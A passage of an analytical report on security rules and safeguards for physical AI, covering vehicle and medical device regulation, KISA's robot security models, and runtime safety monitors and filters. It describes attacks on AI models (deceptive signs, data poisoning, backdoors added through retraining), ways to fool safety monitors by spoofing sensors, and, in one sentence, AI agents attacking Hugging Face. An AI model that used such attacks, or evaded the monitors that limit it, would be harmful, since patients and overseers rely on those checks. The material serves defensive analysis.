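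| Attack | Closest threat in the annex | Safeguard in the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit satellite signal | Spoofed messages, with satellite positioning as an example | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered |
| Laser pulses that deceive a lidar | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Secure systems that have remote access |
| Malicious update | Compromised update procedure | Use secure update procedures |
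| Backdoor in a supplier's model | Software engineered to enable an attack | Follow good development practice |
| Deceptive road sign | Manipulation of what a sensor collects, with a magnet as the example | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |

The annex covers malicious updates well, but it deals poorly with road signs put up to mislead a vehicle. Putting up a sign involves no unauthorised access that could be detected. The annex does not name adversarial images or poisoned training data. UNECE revised the examples of spoofing in 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2021), but they still concern messages, such as those sent between cars.

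UNECE requires carmakers to consider "any other relevant risk" beyond the attacks listed in the annex, and to find another safeguard where the listed one is not sufficient. A carmaker whose vehicles read road signs should therefore assess the published attacks on sign recognition. But the annex has no entry for these attacks, so an assessor who knows little about AI may not notice if the carmaker leaves them out.

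The annex suggests comparing data from different sources to counter manipulated sensors. This could expose a false obstacle that appears in the lidar data but not in the camera images. It would be less effective against a deceptive sign, because two cameras would capture the same words.

The omission will matter more as driving systems change. At a South Korean workshop covered in *KISA "자동차 사이버 공격 6년간 70% 급증...내년 인증 의무화"* (김, 2026), an AI professor at Hanyang University described a shift towards "end-to-end" driving, in which one network turns sensor data directly into control commands. Such a car has fewer messages between driving modules to authenticate, and more of its behaviour depends on what its sensors pick up.

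### Updates, engineering and AI safety

UN Regulation 156 applies a similar two-step procedure to software updates. The authority certifies the carmaker's update management system and then approves the vehicle type. The carmaker must record which software versions each vehicle has, and check before each update whether it affects a function the authority has approved. The carmaker must also protect updates against tampering. If a wireless update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or go into a safe state.

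A retrained perception model is a software update too, so the carmaker has to work out whether it affects an approved function such as emergency braking.

The regulations set duties but do not explain in detail how engineers should meet them. For cybersecurity, carmakers widely use ISO/SAE 21434, which includes a method for rating risks called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The standard also covers how a carmaker and its suppliers divide the work, set and verify security goals, and respond to new vulnerabilities. Engineers compile the results in a cybersecurity case, an evidence-based argument that the product is secure enough.

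Regulation 155 mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's staff should know. Following the standard therefore strongly supports an application but does not guarantee approval. The authority still has to check the carmaker's processes and the vehicle against the regulation itself.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a voluntary, publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It addresses harm from wrong model outputs, design errors and hardware faults, as well as the quality of training data. Because it is mainly about safety, carmakers still need ISO/SAE 21434 to address deliberate attacks.

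Even with both documents, the safety team and the security team can both fail to test how the model responds to a sign designed to mislead it, so the carmaker should make a named team responsible for that testing.

### South Korea's duty on carmakers

South Korea has required cybersecurity certification for new vehicle models since 2025 and will extend the requirement to all models in August 2027, a KISA researcher said at the workshop. Carmakers therefore have until then to certify older models still in production or stop selling them.

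According to the headline of 김's report, cyberattacks on cars rose by 70 per cent in six years. The researcher's figure was 68.8 per cent, and it was for "threat cases", which could include flaws found by researchers as well as real attacks. The report gives no data source, definition of a case, or number of cases at the start or end of the period.

Even if the figure is accurate, it is a weak basis for a risk assessment. Growth of 68.8 per cent over six years is only about 9 per cent a year. The number of connected cars has also been rising, so the figure cannot show whether an individual car has become more likely to be attacked.

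Certification also puts pressure on parts suppliers, because carmakers need evidence from them. On 27 January 2026, KISA, the Automobile Safety Research Institute and the Automotive Convergence Technology Institute published a free manual to help suppliers test their own products. Asia Business Daily's *KISA Publishes Manual to Strengthen Automotive Cybersecurity* reports that the manual follows ISO/SAE 21434 and covers test methods and how to carry out the tests. It continues the three organisations' 2025 manual on risk assessment.

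The manual is meant to be usable by small companies with no security staff and little money, such as one that makes a single brake sensor and has never written a security test. It can help such a company produce evidence that a carmaker will accept, but the company is assessing itself, so the carmaker still has to judge whether the tests were good enough.

### What the FDA asks for

In the United States, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set cybersecurity requirements for "cyber devices" since March 2023. A cyber device is a medical device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), interprets the ability to connect to the internet broadly. A device with a USB port meets this condition even if its manufacturer never meant it to go online, because somebody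 could connect it.

The manufacturer has to include three things in its application to sell the device:

- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including how it will disclose them
- evidence of processes that keep the device and related systems secure, including the supply of patches
- a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, including open-source ones

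The law requires device manufacturers to fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that they can justify, and critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. It doesn't set a number of days for either. The FDA expects the cycle to reflect the risk, so a surgical robot may need a shorter one than a connected thermometer. The agency also warns that an attacker could use a seemingly harmless device to reach others on the same network.

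The guidance itself is not binding, but it explains what evidence the FDA expects. The threat model should cover the whole system around the device, including hospital networks and update servers. Manufacturers should assume that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, block or replay messages. They should also record risks from the supply chain, maintenance and disposal of the device.

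The risk assessment should focus on how easily someone could exploit a vulnerability, because the FDA considers the frequency of past attacks a poor guide to the likelihood of future ones. The FDA therefore recommends a security assessment separate from the usual medical safety assessment, with a method for passing risks from one to the other.

The manufacturer should state the level of support for each software component and the date when support ends, list known vulnerabilities, and assess the risk from each. When a flaw becomes public, a hospital can use this information to find out which of its devices contain the affected component.

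The FDA also asks for diagrams and explanations of the system, including a "multi-patient harm view". This view describes how the device would withstand an attack that affects many patients at once, such as one that restarts all the bedside monitors on a ward. Vehicle and robot makers could adopt this requirement to address fleet-wide harm, where TARA has a gap.

Weak security can keep a medical device off the market. Many manufacturers use the FDA's 510(k) route, showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA gives the example of alarm software for a nursing station that lacks the encryption to resist a newly identified threat. If the manufacturer cannot supply adequate evidence, the agency would probably find that the software is not substantially equivalent.

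Manufacturers can use IEC 81001-5-1, an international standard for secure development of health software, to organise their work. It is closely modelled on the industrial standard IEC 62443-4-1, and the FDA lists both as possible frameworks. A company that sells robots to factories and hospitals could therefore use much the same development process for both. Both standards cover the development process, not the finished device.

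### Attacks on medical AI

The FDA has gone further than UNECE in naming attacks on models, but only in draft guidance. The January 2025 draft, on AI-enabled devices, names data poisoning and "model evasion", in which an attacker changes an input so that the model misclassifies it. It also covers model theft, leaks of training data and attempts to cause performance drift.

Under the draft, manufacturers should explain why their security tests suit the risks to the model. At a minimum, they should carry out penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, and fuzz tests, which feed the software malformed input. Fuzz tests reveal little about a model's vulnerability to evasion, because an adversarial image is usually a valid file. A manufacturer that does only the minimum could miss an evasion attack unless its penetration testers also target the model.

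The suggested safeguards also have limits. Cryptographic hashes can detect changes made to training data after hashing, but not poisoning that occurred before it. Adversarial training, which includes deceptive examples in the training data, can make a model harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary inputs. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they handle that trade-off.

The final cybersecurity guidance says that a change to an algorithm is generally unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the architecture, software structure and connections stay the same. When such a change needs a new application, the manufacturer can submit less security evidence. Retraining a model could count as such a change, yet poisoned training data could add a backdoor without altering the model's structure or any connection.

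The FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change. Manufacturers should not treat retraining as harmless just because the software around the model is unchanged. The issue also affects the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which covers plans for model changes that the agency approves in advance.

The AI guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency also wants to finish the draft guidance on surgical robots it issued in September, and to draft advice on generative AI. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August (FDA, 2026). A manufacturer designing a device now would be sensible to follow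 the AI draft, because the final version may appear before the product reaches reviewers.

### South Korea's medical rules

South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety reviews cybersecurity when it approves medical devices. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ministry's guidelines set minimum requirements for network-connected devices and specify what manufacturers must submit. The guidelines also cover security after sale. The country's Digital Medical Products Act includes software that works as a medical device on an ordinary computer.

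The ministry draws its technical requirements from IEC 62443-4-2, the industrial standard for components. *CIA Triad 확장모델 및 Threat 모델링에 기반한 소프트웨어 의료기기 사이버보안 프레임워크* (한, 2025) refers to seven requirements but lists six. The six match the IEC 62443 headings used for the factory robot cell, but restricted data flow is missing. A manufacturer can leave out a requirement that does not suit its device, but must submit evidence to support the reason.

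These requirements apply to the computer that runs a model, as they do in a factory. For the model itself, 한 notes that manufacturers must also follow separate AI security guidance where relevant. Ko and colleagues describe further duties for AI operators in South Korea, including protecting the integrity of training data. The rules on poisoned data that apply to a medical AI company may therefore be outside the medical cybersecurity guidelines.

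### How the sectors compare

| | Vehicles under UN Regulation 155 | US medical devices | South Korean medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Approval authority or its technical service | FDA | Ministry of Food and Drug Safety |
| What they examine | The company's processes, then each vehicle type | Evidence for each device | Evidence for each device |
| Main evidence | Management system, risk assessment, safeguards, test results | Threat model, risk assessment, software list, test results, patch plan | Evidence for each technical requirement, or a reason for leaving it out |
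| After sale | Monitoring and a report at least once a year | Vulnerability monitoring and patches | Continued management of the requirements |
| Attacks on the model | Sensor tampering named; adversarial images and poisoned data not named | Adversarial inputs and poisoned data named in draft guidance | Separate AI security guidance |

The UN system has the stronger independent check because the authority has to test an actual vehicle. The FDA relies mainly on the manufacturer's documents and tests, although it asks to see the original reports from any outside testers. But the FDA is more specific about the evidence it requires, which includes a software bill of materials that Regulation 155 does not require.

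The rules for vehicles and medical devices also differ on old products. A carmaker's management system has to cover a vehicle type until the last vehicle of that type is out of use. The FDA accepts that support for a medical device will end, provided the manufacturer has told users in advance and explained how the risk passes to them. A hospital that keeps a device after support ends may have to protect it without patches.

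The FDA's draft is more useful than the UN annex on attacks against the model because it gives manufacturers and reviewers a shared list of them. Neither regulatory system sets a minimum standard for how well a model must resist these attacks.

### Which rules cover the medicine robot?

Regulation 155 does not apply to the hospital's medicine robot because it is not a road vehicle, even though it has wheels, a motor and several control units. Whether the robot is a medical device depends largely on its intended use. US law generally defines a device by purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. A robot that only carries sealed medicines from the pharmacy to a nurse probably does not qualify, although a badly timed movement could injure a patient.

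If the robot's manufacturer added a function that measured patients' temperatures to help diagnose illness, that function would probably be a medical device. Section 524B would then apply if the robot could connect to the internet. The FDA counts software for a product's other functions among the related systems the manufacturer must consider, so the navigation software could become part of the review.

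Without that function, a hospital could use the same navigation software on the ward without FDA review, even though its speed limit would be just as easy to tamper with and a patient in the corridor could be hurt just as badly. A manufacturer could also have a reason to avoid medical claims, because they mean more work and a slower route to market.

Medical device rules might still affect the robot indirectly. If the robot exchanges data with a medical device, the device's manufacturer should include that connection in its threat model. This protects the device from the robot but does not require the robot's manufacturer to fix the robot's software.

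In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation will cover the robot from January 2027. Raising the robot's speed limit would clearly create a machinery hazard, but it is less clear that altering its delivery list would. The Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on products with digital elements, should cover more of the robot's security when its main duties apply from December 2027. That law excludes medical devices and type-approved vehicles because they have their own rules, so the robot would be exempt if it were a medical device.

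A hospital buying the robot before then, or in a country with no similar law, can put the missing requirements into its contract. The FDA's guidance is a good starting point. The hospital could ask for a threat model, a software bill of materials, deadlines for patches, the date when support ends and an explanation of what would happen if someone took over all twelve robots. It should also require tests with deceptive signs, because the robot reads text. The hospital would then need someone able to judge the answers, which an authority does for cars and medical devices.

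## What South Korea's KISA is specifying

A South Korean hospital that has to write its own security requirements for a medicine robot can draw on guidance from KISA, the Korea Internet & Security Agency. KISA issued an updated security model for robots in March 2026 and plans to release one for physical AI at the end of December. It is also revising a separate guide to AI security, which may include advice on physical AI.

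### What force the documents have

KISA is a state agency under the Ministry of Science and ICT. Its security models are voluntary, but a contract can make them binding. If a hospital makes a completed KISA checklist a condition of purchase, a supplier that gives false answers may be in breach.

South Korea also has an official security certificate, ISMS-P, which covers how a company manages information security and personal data. 아이뉴스24's *일상화된 AI 해킹* (2026) reports a talk by 곽훈 of the Korean Fire Protection Association, who said that ISMS-P applies to only about 1,500 companies. A small robot maker may well have no certificate, and even if it has one, the certificate does not cover the robot's resistance to attack.

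KISA writes security models for industries that particular regions depend on, and 방 lists the eight it has finished. The first five, completed by 2022, cover driverless cars, smart cities, smart factories, digital healthcare, and immersive content such as virtual reality. Models for smart ships, robots and space followed in 2024 and 2025. These industries overlap, so the maker of a hospital robot may need both the robot and healthcare models.

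### From threat diagram to inspection item

The English short version of the *Autonomous Vehicles Security Model* shows how KISA builds such a document. Its developers first surveyed driverless services and drew a data flow diagram for each of the seven types they found, including shuttles, deliveries and platooning (driving in a close convoy). Only the diagrams for a shuttle and a telematics service are detailed, because the developers had done security consulting on both. They had only public information about the others, so they drew simple, general diagrams. A driverless taxi company would therefore have to draw its own detailed diagram.

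The developers then used STRIDE to find threats to the vehicle, its communication channels and the backend servers, and matched each threat with security technologies. The checklist comes last, and these examples trace one threat in each area to a related inspection item.

| Area | Threat | Suggested technology | Related inspection item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Altered firmware | Secure boot, secure updates, a chip that protects keys | Check before an update that nobody has tampered with the software |
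| Communication channel | Forged messages | Encrypted and authenticated connections | Detect and block malicious messages from other vehicles or the roadside |
| Backend | Leaked information | Firewall, database encryption, access control | Prevent leaks of vehicle data through unauthorised internet access |

According to the model, the checklist has 315 items, but the numbers in its table add up to 316: 191 administrative, 118 technical and seven physical. The administrative items include fostering a cybersecurity culture, defining risk classes and appointing a chief information security officer. An inspector can judge many of these from documents, so a high overall score could hide serious technical failures. A buyer should ask for the technical results separately.

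Every item has a code, but some items share the same one. V-2-3-ASS-01, for instance, refers to three different requirements in the part on risk assessment. A supplier that reports its results should quote each item's wording as well as its code.

Many items also lack a pass mark. One requires the carmaker to detect and block malicious messages but sets no minimum detection rate or limit on false alarms, so two inspectors could test the same car and reach opposite conclusions. The checklist is therefore more useful for finding security issues that have been overlooked than for comparing products.

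The car model is weakest on attacks against learned models. One item covers interference with sensors, and another covers manipulation of the data they collect, using the same magnet example as the annex to UN Regulation 155. The table of threats includes false information sent over a communication channel but not deceptive road signs or poisoned training data. Its developers worked from the UN rules and a draft of ISO/SAE 21434, before vision-language models that can act on the text of a sign came into use.

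### The March 2026 manuals

In March 2026, the ministry and KISA released security manuals for robots, ships and space. The Asia Business Daily's *Security Guides for Shipping, Space, and Robotics Industries Released* describes them as preparation for the spread of physical AI. Anyone can download them for free from KISA's website.

The robot manual has two parts, an updated robot security model and a commentary on its requirements. According to DigitalToday, it gives countermeasures for industrial, service and medical robots and includes a checklist. The ministry and KISA upgraded the model to the level of rules abroad, such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and IEC 62443. They want companies to use it when developing robots and preparing them for export.

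KISA's manual covers all three types of robot, which is useful for the medicine robot because it falls outside ISO 10218 and probably does not count as a medical device. Under the manual, it should fit as either a service robot or a medical robot. The hospital could ask the supplier to complete both sets of requirements, since the robot moves among patients regardless of how the supplier classifies it.

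A completed KISA checklist may save an exporter some work on the Cyber Resilience Act's conformity assessment but does not replace it, so exporters should be careful with the claim that the manual matches foreign rules. Neither news report gives the IEC 62443 security level that KISA used or mentions attacks on a robot's AI model. A hospital that relies on the manual should add its own requirements for defending against deceptive signs and poisoned training data.

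The ship manual includes a new security model for remotely controlled ships with no crew on board, the third of the International Maritime Organization's four degrees of autonomy. KISA identified threats for each operating scenario and set out how to respond. The response procedures matter more on these ships than on crewed ones because nobody is on board to switch to manual control.

The ministry and KISA also added a commentary and a casebook to the older smart-ship model, and worked with HMM Ocean Service, SK Shipping and Hyundai LNG Shipping to write security guidelines for shipping companies. There are also training materials for crews and a poster with eight security rules.

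The space manual consists of a security model and a commentary. It covers ground stations that satellite operators rent through the cloud, and supply-chain security from a satellite's design to its dismantling. Its checklist has 53 items, about a sixth as many as the one for driverless cars, so a small company is more likely to complete it.

### Two documents that deal with physical AI

KISA now has two projects that bear directly on physical AI, and they are easy to confuse.

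| | Security model for the physical AI industry | AI Security Guide, second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Physical AI | AI agents |
| Place of physical AI | The whole document | Possibly some common controls |
| Earlier version | None | First edition, 2025 |
| Timing | Release planned for the end of December 2026 | In development since September 2026 or earlier |
| Announced contents | No list of items | A checklist for managing risks |

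The security model is the ninth in KISA's industry series. 박진완, who heads KISA's regional information security division, said at a briefing that development was in its final stage, 방 reported on 6 December. 방 does not list threats, security levels or test methods. On the same day, 이데일리's *'로봇 해킹' 피해 얼마나 클까…보안기준 마련* (2026) referred to a KISA document that contains security items for physical AI and whose title starts with "AX", a Korean abbreviation for AI transformation. This may be the security model under its full title.

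If KISA keeps to its usual method, the model will contain a system diagram, a list of threats, countermeasures and a checklist. KISA's treatment of learned models is harder to predict. It could add a few items on AI to the robot checklist, or it could cover the path from training data through perception to movement. The second approach would fill a gap, since the UN annex, ISO 10218 and the car model don't cover that path.

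The AI Security Guide is mainly about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. KISA announced on 15 September that it was developing a new edition, according to 김's *KISA, 자율 AI 에이전트 대상 보안 가이드 2.0 개발*. The News International's *South Korea to develop strict security guidelines for autonomous AI agents* (2026) reports that KISA told Reuters the new edition would address security problems that arise when companies use agents, and "could include" common controls for physical AI.

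KISA also said the guide was not aimed specifically at very capable models like those behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents created by OpenAI attacked the platform in July.

KISA's statement described a guide with a checklist. The News International goes further, reporting that the framework will introduce "mandatory control principles" for developers, service providers and business users, but it does not attribute those words to KISA. Companies should treat the guide as advice unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires it.

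According to the same article, the guide will probably focus on what an agent is authorized to do and on records of who was responsible for its actions. Both would matter to a hospital that used an agent to schedule its medicine-delivery robots. The agent needs permission to request deliveries, but it doesn't need to change a robot's speed limit. If it could change the limit, someone who deceived the agent could cause a collision without connecting to the robot.

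### Penetration tests and a damage study in 2027

In 2027, KISA also plans to run penetration tests on the robot industry and study the economic damage that cyberattacks on robots could cause. Neither 방 nor 이데일리 reports how many robots KISA will test, whether the testers will attack the AI models as well as the network connections, or whether KISA will publish the results.

The tests could improve the checklists. If most robots fail the same few items, KISA can tell small companies to start with those. The 38 vulnerabilities that researchers found in three consumer robots suggest that missing authentication would be among the most common failures. If only three or four volunteers' products were tested, the evidence would be much weaker, because companies that volunteer probably have better security than the rest.

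The damage study is difficult for a different reason, because much of the loss can fall on companies that were not attacked. 곽훈 gave the example of a 2022 cyberattack on Kojima, a Toyota supplier, which stopped production at 14 Toyota plants in Japan for a day. A study that counted only Kojima's own repairs would have missed most of the cost. Economic figures are also a poor measure of injuries, so they are not enough on their own for a robot maker to decide how much security it needs.

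Insurers could use the results too. 곽훈 said that nothing yet links a company's security to its insurance premium. His association surveyed 300 security staff and found that 67.7 per cent had heard of cyber insurance, but only 6.9 per cent reported having it.

### Standards work at TTA and KOSA

South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), which develops information technology standards, has two groups working on related subjects. DigitalToday's *TTA sets up dedicated project group for AI security standardisation* describes the first, Project Group 507, which covers the security of AI systems, privacy, methods for evaluating AI security, generative AI and agents. The group plans to account for model theft, prompt injection and adversarial attacks in its standards.

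The second is PASA, an industry forum on physical AI that started in August 2026 with support from the ministry. About 20 companies belong to it, including the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, and a professor at the research university KAIST chairs it (한, 2026, *피지컬 AI 국제표준 선점 나선다…KOSA·TTA, 산업계 협력 강화*). TTA works with the forum alongside KOSA, the trade association for AI and software companies.

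PASA intends to define physical AI, make robots and AI systems from different companies work together, and set rules for managing data from collection to use. It also wants a way to check whether a model trained in simulation works reliably in the real world. This would be valuable for safety, but an ordinary reliability test doesn't measure how the model holds up against a deliberate attack.

Project Group 507 covers attacks on AI, while PASA covers machines that move. Unless they coordinate, each could expect the other to cover attacks on AI that make a machine move. A joint standard could require, for example, that a robot keep to its speed limit even when someone puts up a sign designed to mislead it.

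TTA wants to turn PASA's forum standards into Korean association standards, then national and finally international ones. 한 reports no specific proposal to ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) or ITU-T, the standards arm of the UN's telecommunications agency. At an October seminar, an ETRI researcher gave a talk on where physical AI standardisation should start. The work seems to be at an early stage, so a hospital that wants a robot in 2027 can't wait for the result.

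### The AI Basic Act

Unlike KISA's guides, South Korea's AI Basic Act is binding. It has been in force since 22 January 2026 and puts extra duties on companies that provide "high-impact" AI. This means AI that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights in the areas the Act lists, including energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices and transport. The companies must manage risks, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records of what they did.

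A driverless taxi and a waterworks controller that uses machine learning are therefore likely to count as high-impact AI. It is less clear whether the medicine robot does, because it works in healthcare but makes no medical decisions. Manufacturing is not on the list, so a factory arm that could injure a worker may not count as high-impact AI.

The Act sets general duties and contains no technical tests for robots. A company could use a completed KISA checklist to help show that it manages risks, but the checklist may not be enough. For example, human oversight requires someone who can actually intervene, and a supervisor in another building may be too far away to stop a robot in time.

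### How far a checklist can help

In the talk that 김 reported in June, Kim Soo-hyung, who heads ETRI's research on AI and data security, named four obstacles to securing physical AI: varied hardware, the delay that security processing adds, trust among several suppliers, and surroundings that nobody can fully anticipate in training or testing. A checklist can help with all four, but much more with some than with others.

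The checklist helps most with suppliers. Kim said that permissions and trust become harder to manage when several companies build a machine together. A checklist can include questions with definite answers, such as who holds each secret key, who can log in and who must supply patches. The car model includes a group of supply-chain items. The main risk is that each company completes its own list and nobody checks the combined system. For instance, the lift company and the robot maker might both pass even though false reports from the lifts could strand all twelve robots.

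KISA's division into industrial, service and medical robots is a reasonable start for dealing with varied hardware. Kim pointed out that machines also differ in shape, sensors, middleware and surroundings. An item that covers them all tends to be vague, and making it more precise may make it wrong for some machines. For example, "stop on loss of connection" suits a robot in an empty corridor but could make someone in a powered exoskeleton fall. KISA could use a short common list and add separate items for each kind of machine.

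Delay is more difficult, because a security measure can create a hazard. At 1.4 m/s, the medicine robot needs 0.77 metres to stop, and its scanner reacts at 0.8 metres. That 3-centimetre margin allows about 21 milliseconds of extra delay. If encryption between the scanner and the brakes added 50 milliseconds, the robot would need 0.84 metres and could hit a patient. An inspector who checked only for encryption would approve the change. The item should therefore also set a maximum time from detection to braking, and the supplier should measure it with all security features switched on.

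A checklist is least useful for surroundings that nobody can fully test. It can require a supplier to test the robot with deceptive signs, but nobody can list every sign, reflection or arrangement of beds. As with the factory robot cell, a better item would be to check whether a part that doesn't depend on the AI model can still prevent injury.

Kim wants technology that goes beyond a checklist. In his proposal, the layers of a machine would share information about risks, and a control system would plan and carry out a response on its own. This might catch an attack that no inspector had foreseen. But an attacker who fed the control system false warnings might be able to use it to stop or steer the machine.

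Some South Korean critics consider checklists part of the problem. The lawyer 이상직 argues that rigid legal requirements drawn from past incidents make companies concentrate on compliance. His column, 이 (2026), in *[이상직 변호사의 생성과 소멸] 〈33〉AI시대 보안(중)*, adds that these requirements leave the whole market with nearly the same defences, which gives attackers one huge shared target. The argument is weaker for a voluntary guide than for a law. It is also weak for basic requirements, because a hundred robots with no authentication are easier to attack than a hundred that all use the same sound method.

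*보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (2026), a vulnerability reporting and disclosure plan from South Korea's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), describes the country's security checks as mostly one-off and static. This is a serious weakness for physical AI because a robot can pass a check in January and receive a retrained model in February, and the January check would not have tested the new model for a backdoor.

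Cost may limit the checklists more than any of these objections. According to KISA figures reported by 방, 92 per cent of companies with at least 250 employees have an organisation for security policy, but only 28.8 per cent of those with 10 to 49 employees do. Security budgets are below 5 million won (a few thousand US dollars) at 70.4 per cent of companies, and only 1 per cent spend more than 100 million won. In response to security incidents, 41.4 per cent reported taking no particular action.

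A company with a budget of 5 million won could spend less than 16,000 won, about the price of a lunch, on each of the 315 items in the car model. At half an hour an item, one employee would need about four weeks to fill in the answers, before fixing anything. The spending figures cover companies in general, and robot makers may spend more. But a small robot maker could easily spend its whole budget on paperwork and have nothing left for a penetration test.

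The public budget for helping regional small and medium-sized companies with security fell from 155.5 billion won in 2023 to 48.8 billion in 2025, then rose to 58 billion in 2026. In 2026 KISA provided consulting and security packages to 104 companies and subscriptions to outside security services to 394. In February 2027 it will invite applications for a version of the subscription service that uses AI. Such services can protect a robot maker's office and cloud accounts, but they do not close the debug port on the robot.

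KISA could make the physical AI model more useful to these companies by marking the few items that prevent injury and cost little, such as a different password for each robot, signed updates and a speed limit that the AI cannot change. A company could do those first and leave the items on security culture until it has someone to work on them.

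## Choosing and placing the safeguards

A hospital that can afford only a few safeguards should start with those that still limit injuries after an attacker has taken over the AI model and the robot's main computer. Physical limits do this best. A monitor that overrides dangerous movements comes next, followed by checks on the model's sensor data and on which instructions it follows. Signatures, passwords and separate networks make a takeover less likely but do little to limit injuries afterwards. The hospital still needs them, because a speed limit can't stop an intruder from sending a patient the wrong drug.

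### Limits the AI cannot change

Under its threat model, the medicine robot needs a speed limit that the navigation software cannot alter. This limit fits best in the motor drive, the electronics that power the wheels. The drive caps the speed at 1.4 m/s whatever command it receives, and only a technician connected by cable can change the cap. Lower gearing would be an even stronger safeguard, because it limits speed mechanically and cannot be reprogrammed.

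A lower speed also makes a collision less severe, because a robot's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. A 60-kilogram robot carries about 59 joules at 1.4 m/s and about 15 joules at half that speed. For robots that work in contact with people, Feng and colleagues point to ISO/TS 15066, which lists how much force, pressure and energy a human body can tolerate.

The laser scanner is an independent safety function. It has its own sensor and processor and a direct connection to the brakes, so it keeps working even if an intruder controls the main computer.

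These limits slow deliveries. A 200-metre trip takes 143 seconds at 1.4 m/s, compared with 100 seconds at 2 m/s. The limits are also crude, because the speed cap is the same in an empty corridor as beside a patient on crutches, and a scanner that sweeps one horizontal plane at ankle height can miss an arm hanging from a bed.

### The Simplex arrangement

A runtime monitor can adjust the limits to the situation. In the classic design, called Simplex, a capable but unproven controller normally drives the machine, and the monitor can switch to a simple controller whose behaviour engineers can prove. The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still bring the machine to safety, so engineers calculate in advance the positions and speeds from which the simple controller can always recover.

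The backup should be a different kind of controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplication leaves a system vulnerable to design faults that both copies share. For example, if a misleading sign caused a neural network to make an error, an identical copy would make the same error.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the arrangement on a small rover. Two isolated virtual machines shared one chip. One ran the neural network and had the camera and an internet connection. The other ran the monitor and had the lidar and the only connection to the motors, but no internet access. As an obstacle came closer, the monitor capped the speed at 1.5 m/s, then 1 m/s, and finally stopped the rover until a person approved a restart.

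To simulate an attack, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands, to a maximum of 2 m/s. The rover still completed its course because the monitor cut the speed whenever the rover got too close to the walls. In another test, they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the length of one lidar cycle.

The attack was mild, as the researchers acknowledge, and it did not involve the lidar or the isolation between the virtual machines. The safe side also used two of the four processor cores, and the design took a lot of work because the team had to assign every sensor and port to one side or the other.

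Simplex can also interrupt the capable controller more often than necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the capable controller's freedom depends on how closely the simple controller's certified range matches its true range.

### Control barrier functions

A safety filter is a monitor that changes a dangerous command as little as possible instead of switching controllers. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that stays at or above zero while the machine is safe. For the medicine robot, h can be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the stopping distance from the threat model. A positive h means the robot still has room to stop.

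The filter also limits how fast h may shrink. For a machine that acts in steps, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, give a condition that amounts to

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now),

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.2, h can lose at most a fifth of its value in each step. It can approach zero but never cross it, so the robot slows down gradually. From the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the original.

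Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s and a patient is standing 1 metre ahead. The stopping distance is 0.45 metres, so h is 0.55 metres. After the next 0.1-second step, h must be at least 0.44 metres. The AI model misreads the scene and commands the robot to speed up to 1.2 m/s.

| Command | Distance after the step | Stopping distance | h | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 1.2 m/s | 0.89 m | 0.60 m | 0.29 m | No |
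| Stay at 1.0 m/s | 0.90 m | 0.45 m | 0.45 m | Yes |

The filter overrides the model and sends 1.01 m/s, the highest speed that meets the condition. At 1.2 m/s the robot could still have stopped in time, but it would have used up nearly half its margin in a tenth of a second. A larger γ would let the robot keep its speed for longer, but it would then have to brake harder. A smaller γ would make it slow down earlier, which could cause delays in a busy corridor.

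The guarantee depends on conditions that a hospital can't always meet. The braking figures have to be accurate, which they won't be if the floor is wet. At least one command has to meet the filter's condition, but there may be none if a patient walks quickly towards the robot. Jäger and colleagues note that filters can cause chattering, in which the commands switch rapidly back and forth.

### When the monitor's sensor is spoofed

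A filter that receives a false distance calculates a false h. If an attacker makes the lidar report the patient at 3 metres instead of 1, h is 2.55 metres and the filter allows the faster speed. The separate scanner would still stop the robot, unless the attacker had spoofed that too.

Tan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a real drone. They falsified one of the drone's position readings in four ways while an ordinary safety filter was supposed to keep it inside a six-metre square. Random noise did no harm, but the drone left the square when they fixed the reading at a constant value, scaled it down or shifted it by 1.5 metres.

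The improved filter cross-checks the sensors by leaving out each reading in turn and testing whether the recent history of the others fits the way the drone moves. It keeps every position that passes and allows only commands that are safe for all of them. If no command qualified, the drone would hover. With this filter, the drone returned to the square and stayed there.

The method assumes that at most one of the drone's eight readings is false and that normal sensor noise stays within a known limit. The experiment was also an easier test than a real attack, because the two position feeds were copies of a single feed and the researchers altered one copy in software. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) covers attacks that falsify so many sensors that the true state can't be determined. The filter then has to guard against every possible state,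 and there may be no command that is safe for all of them.

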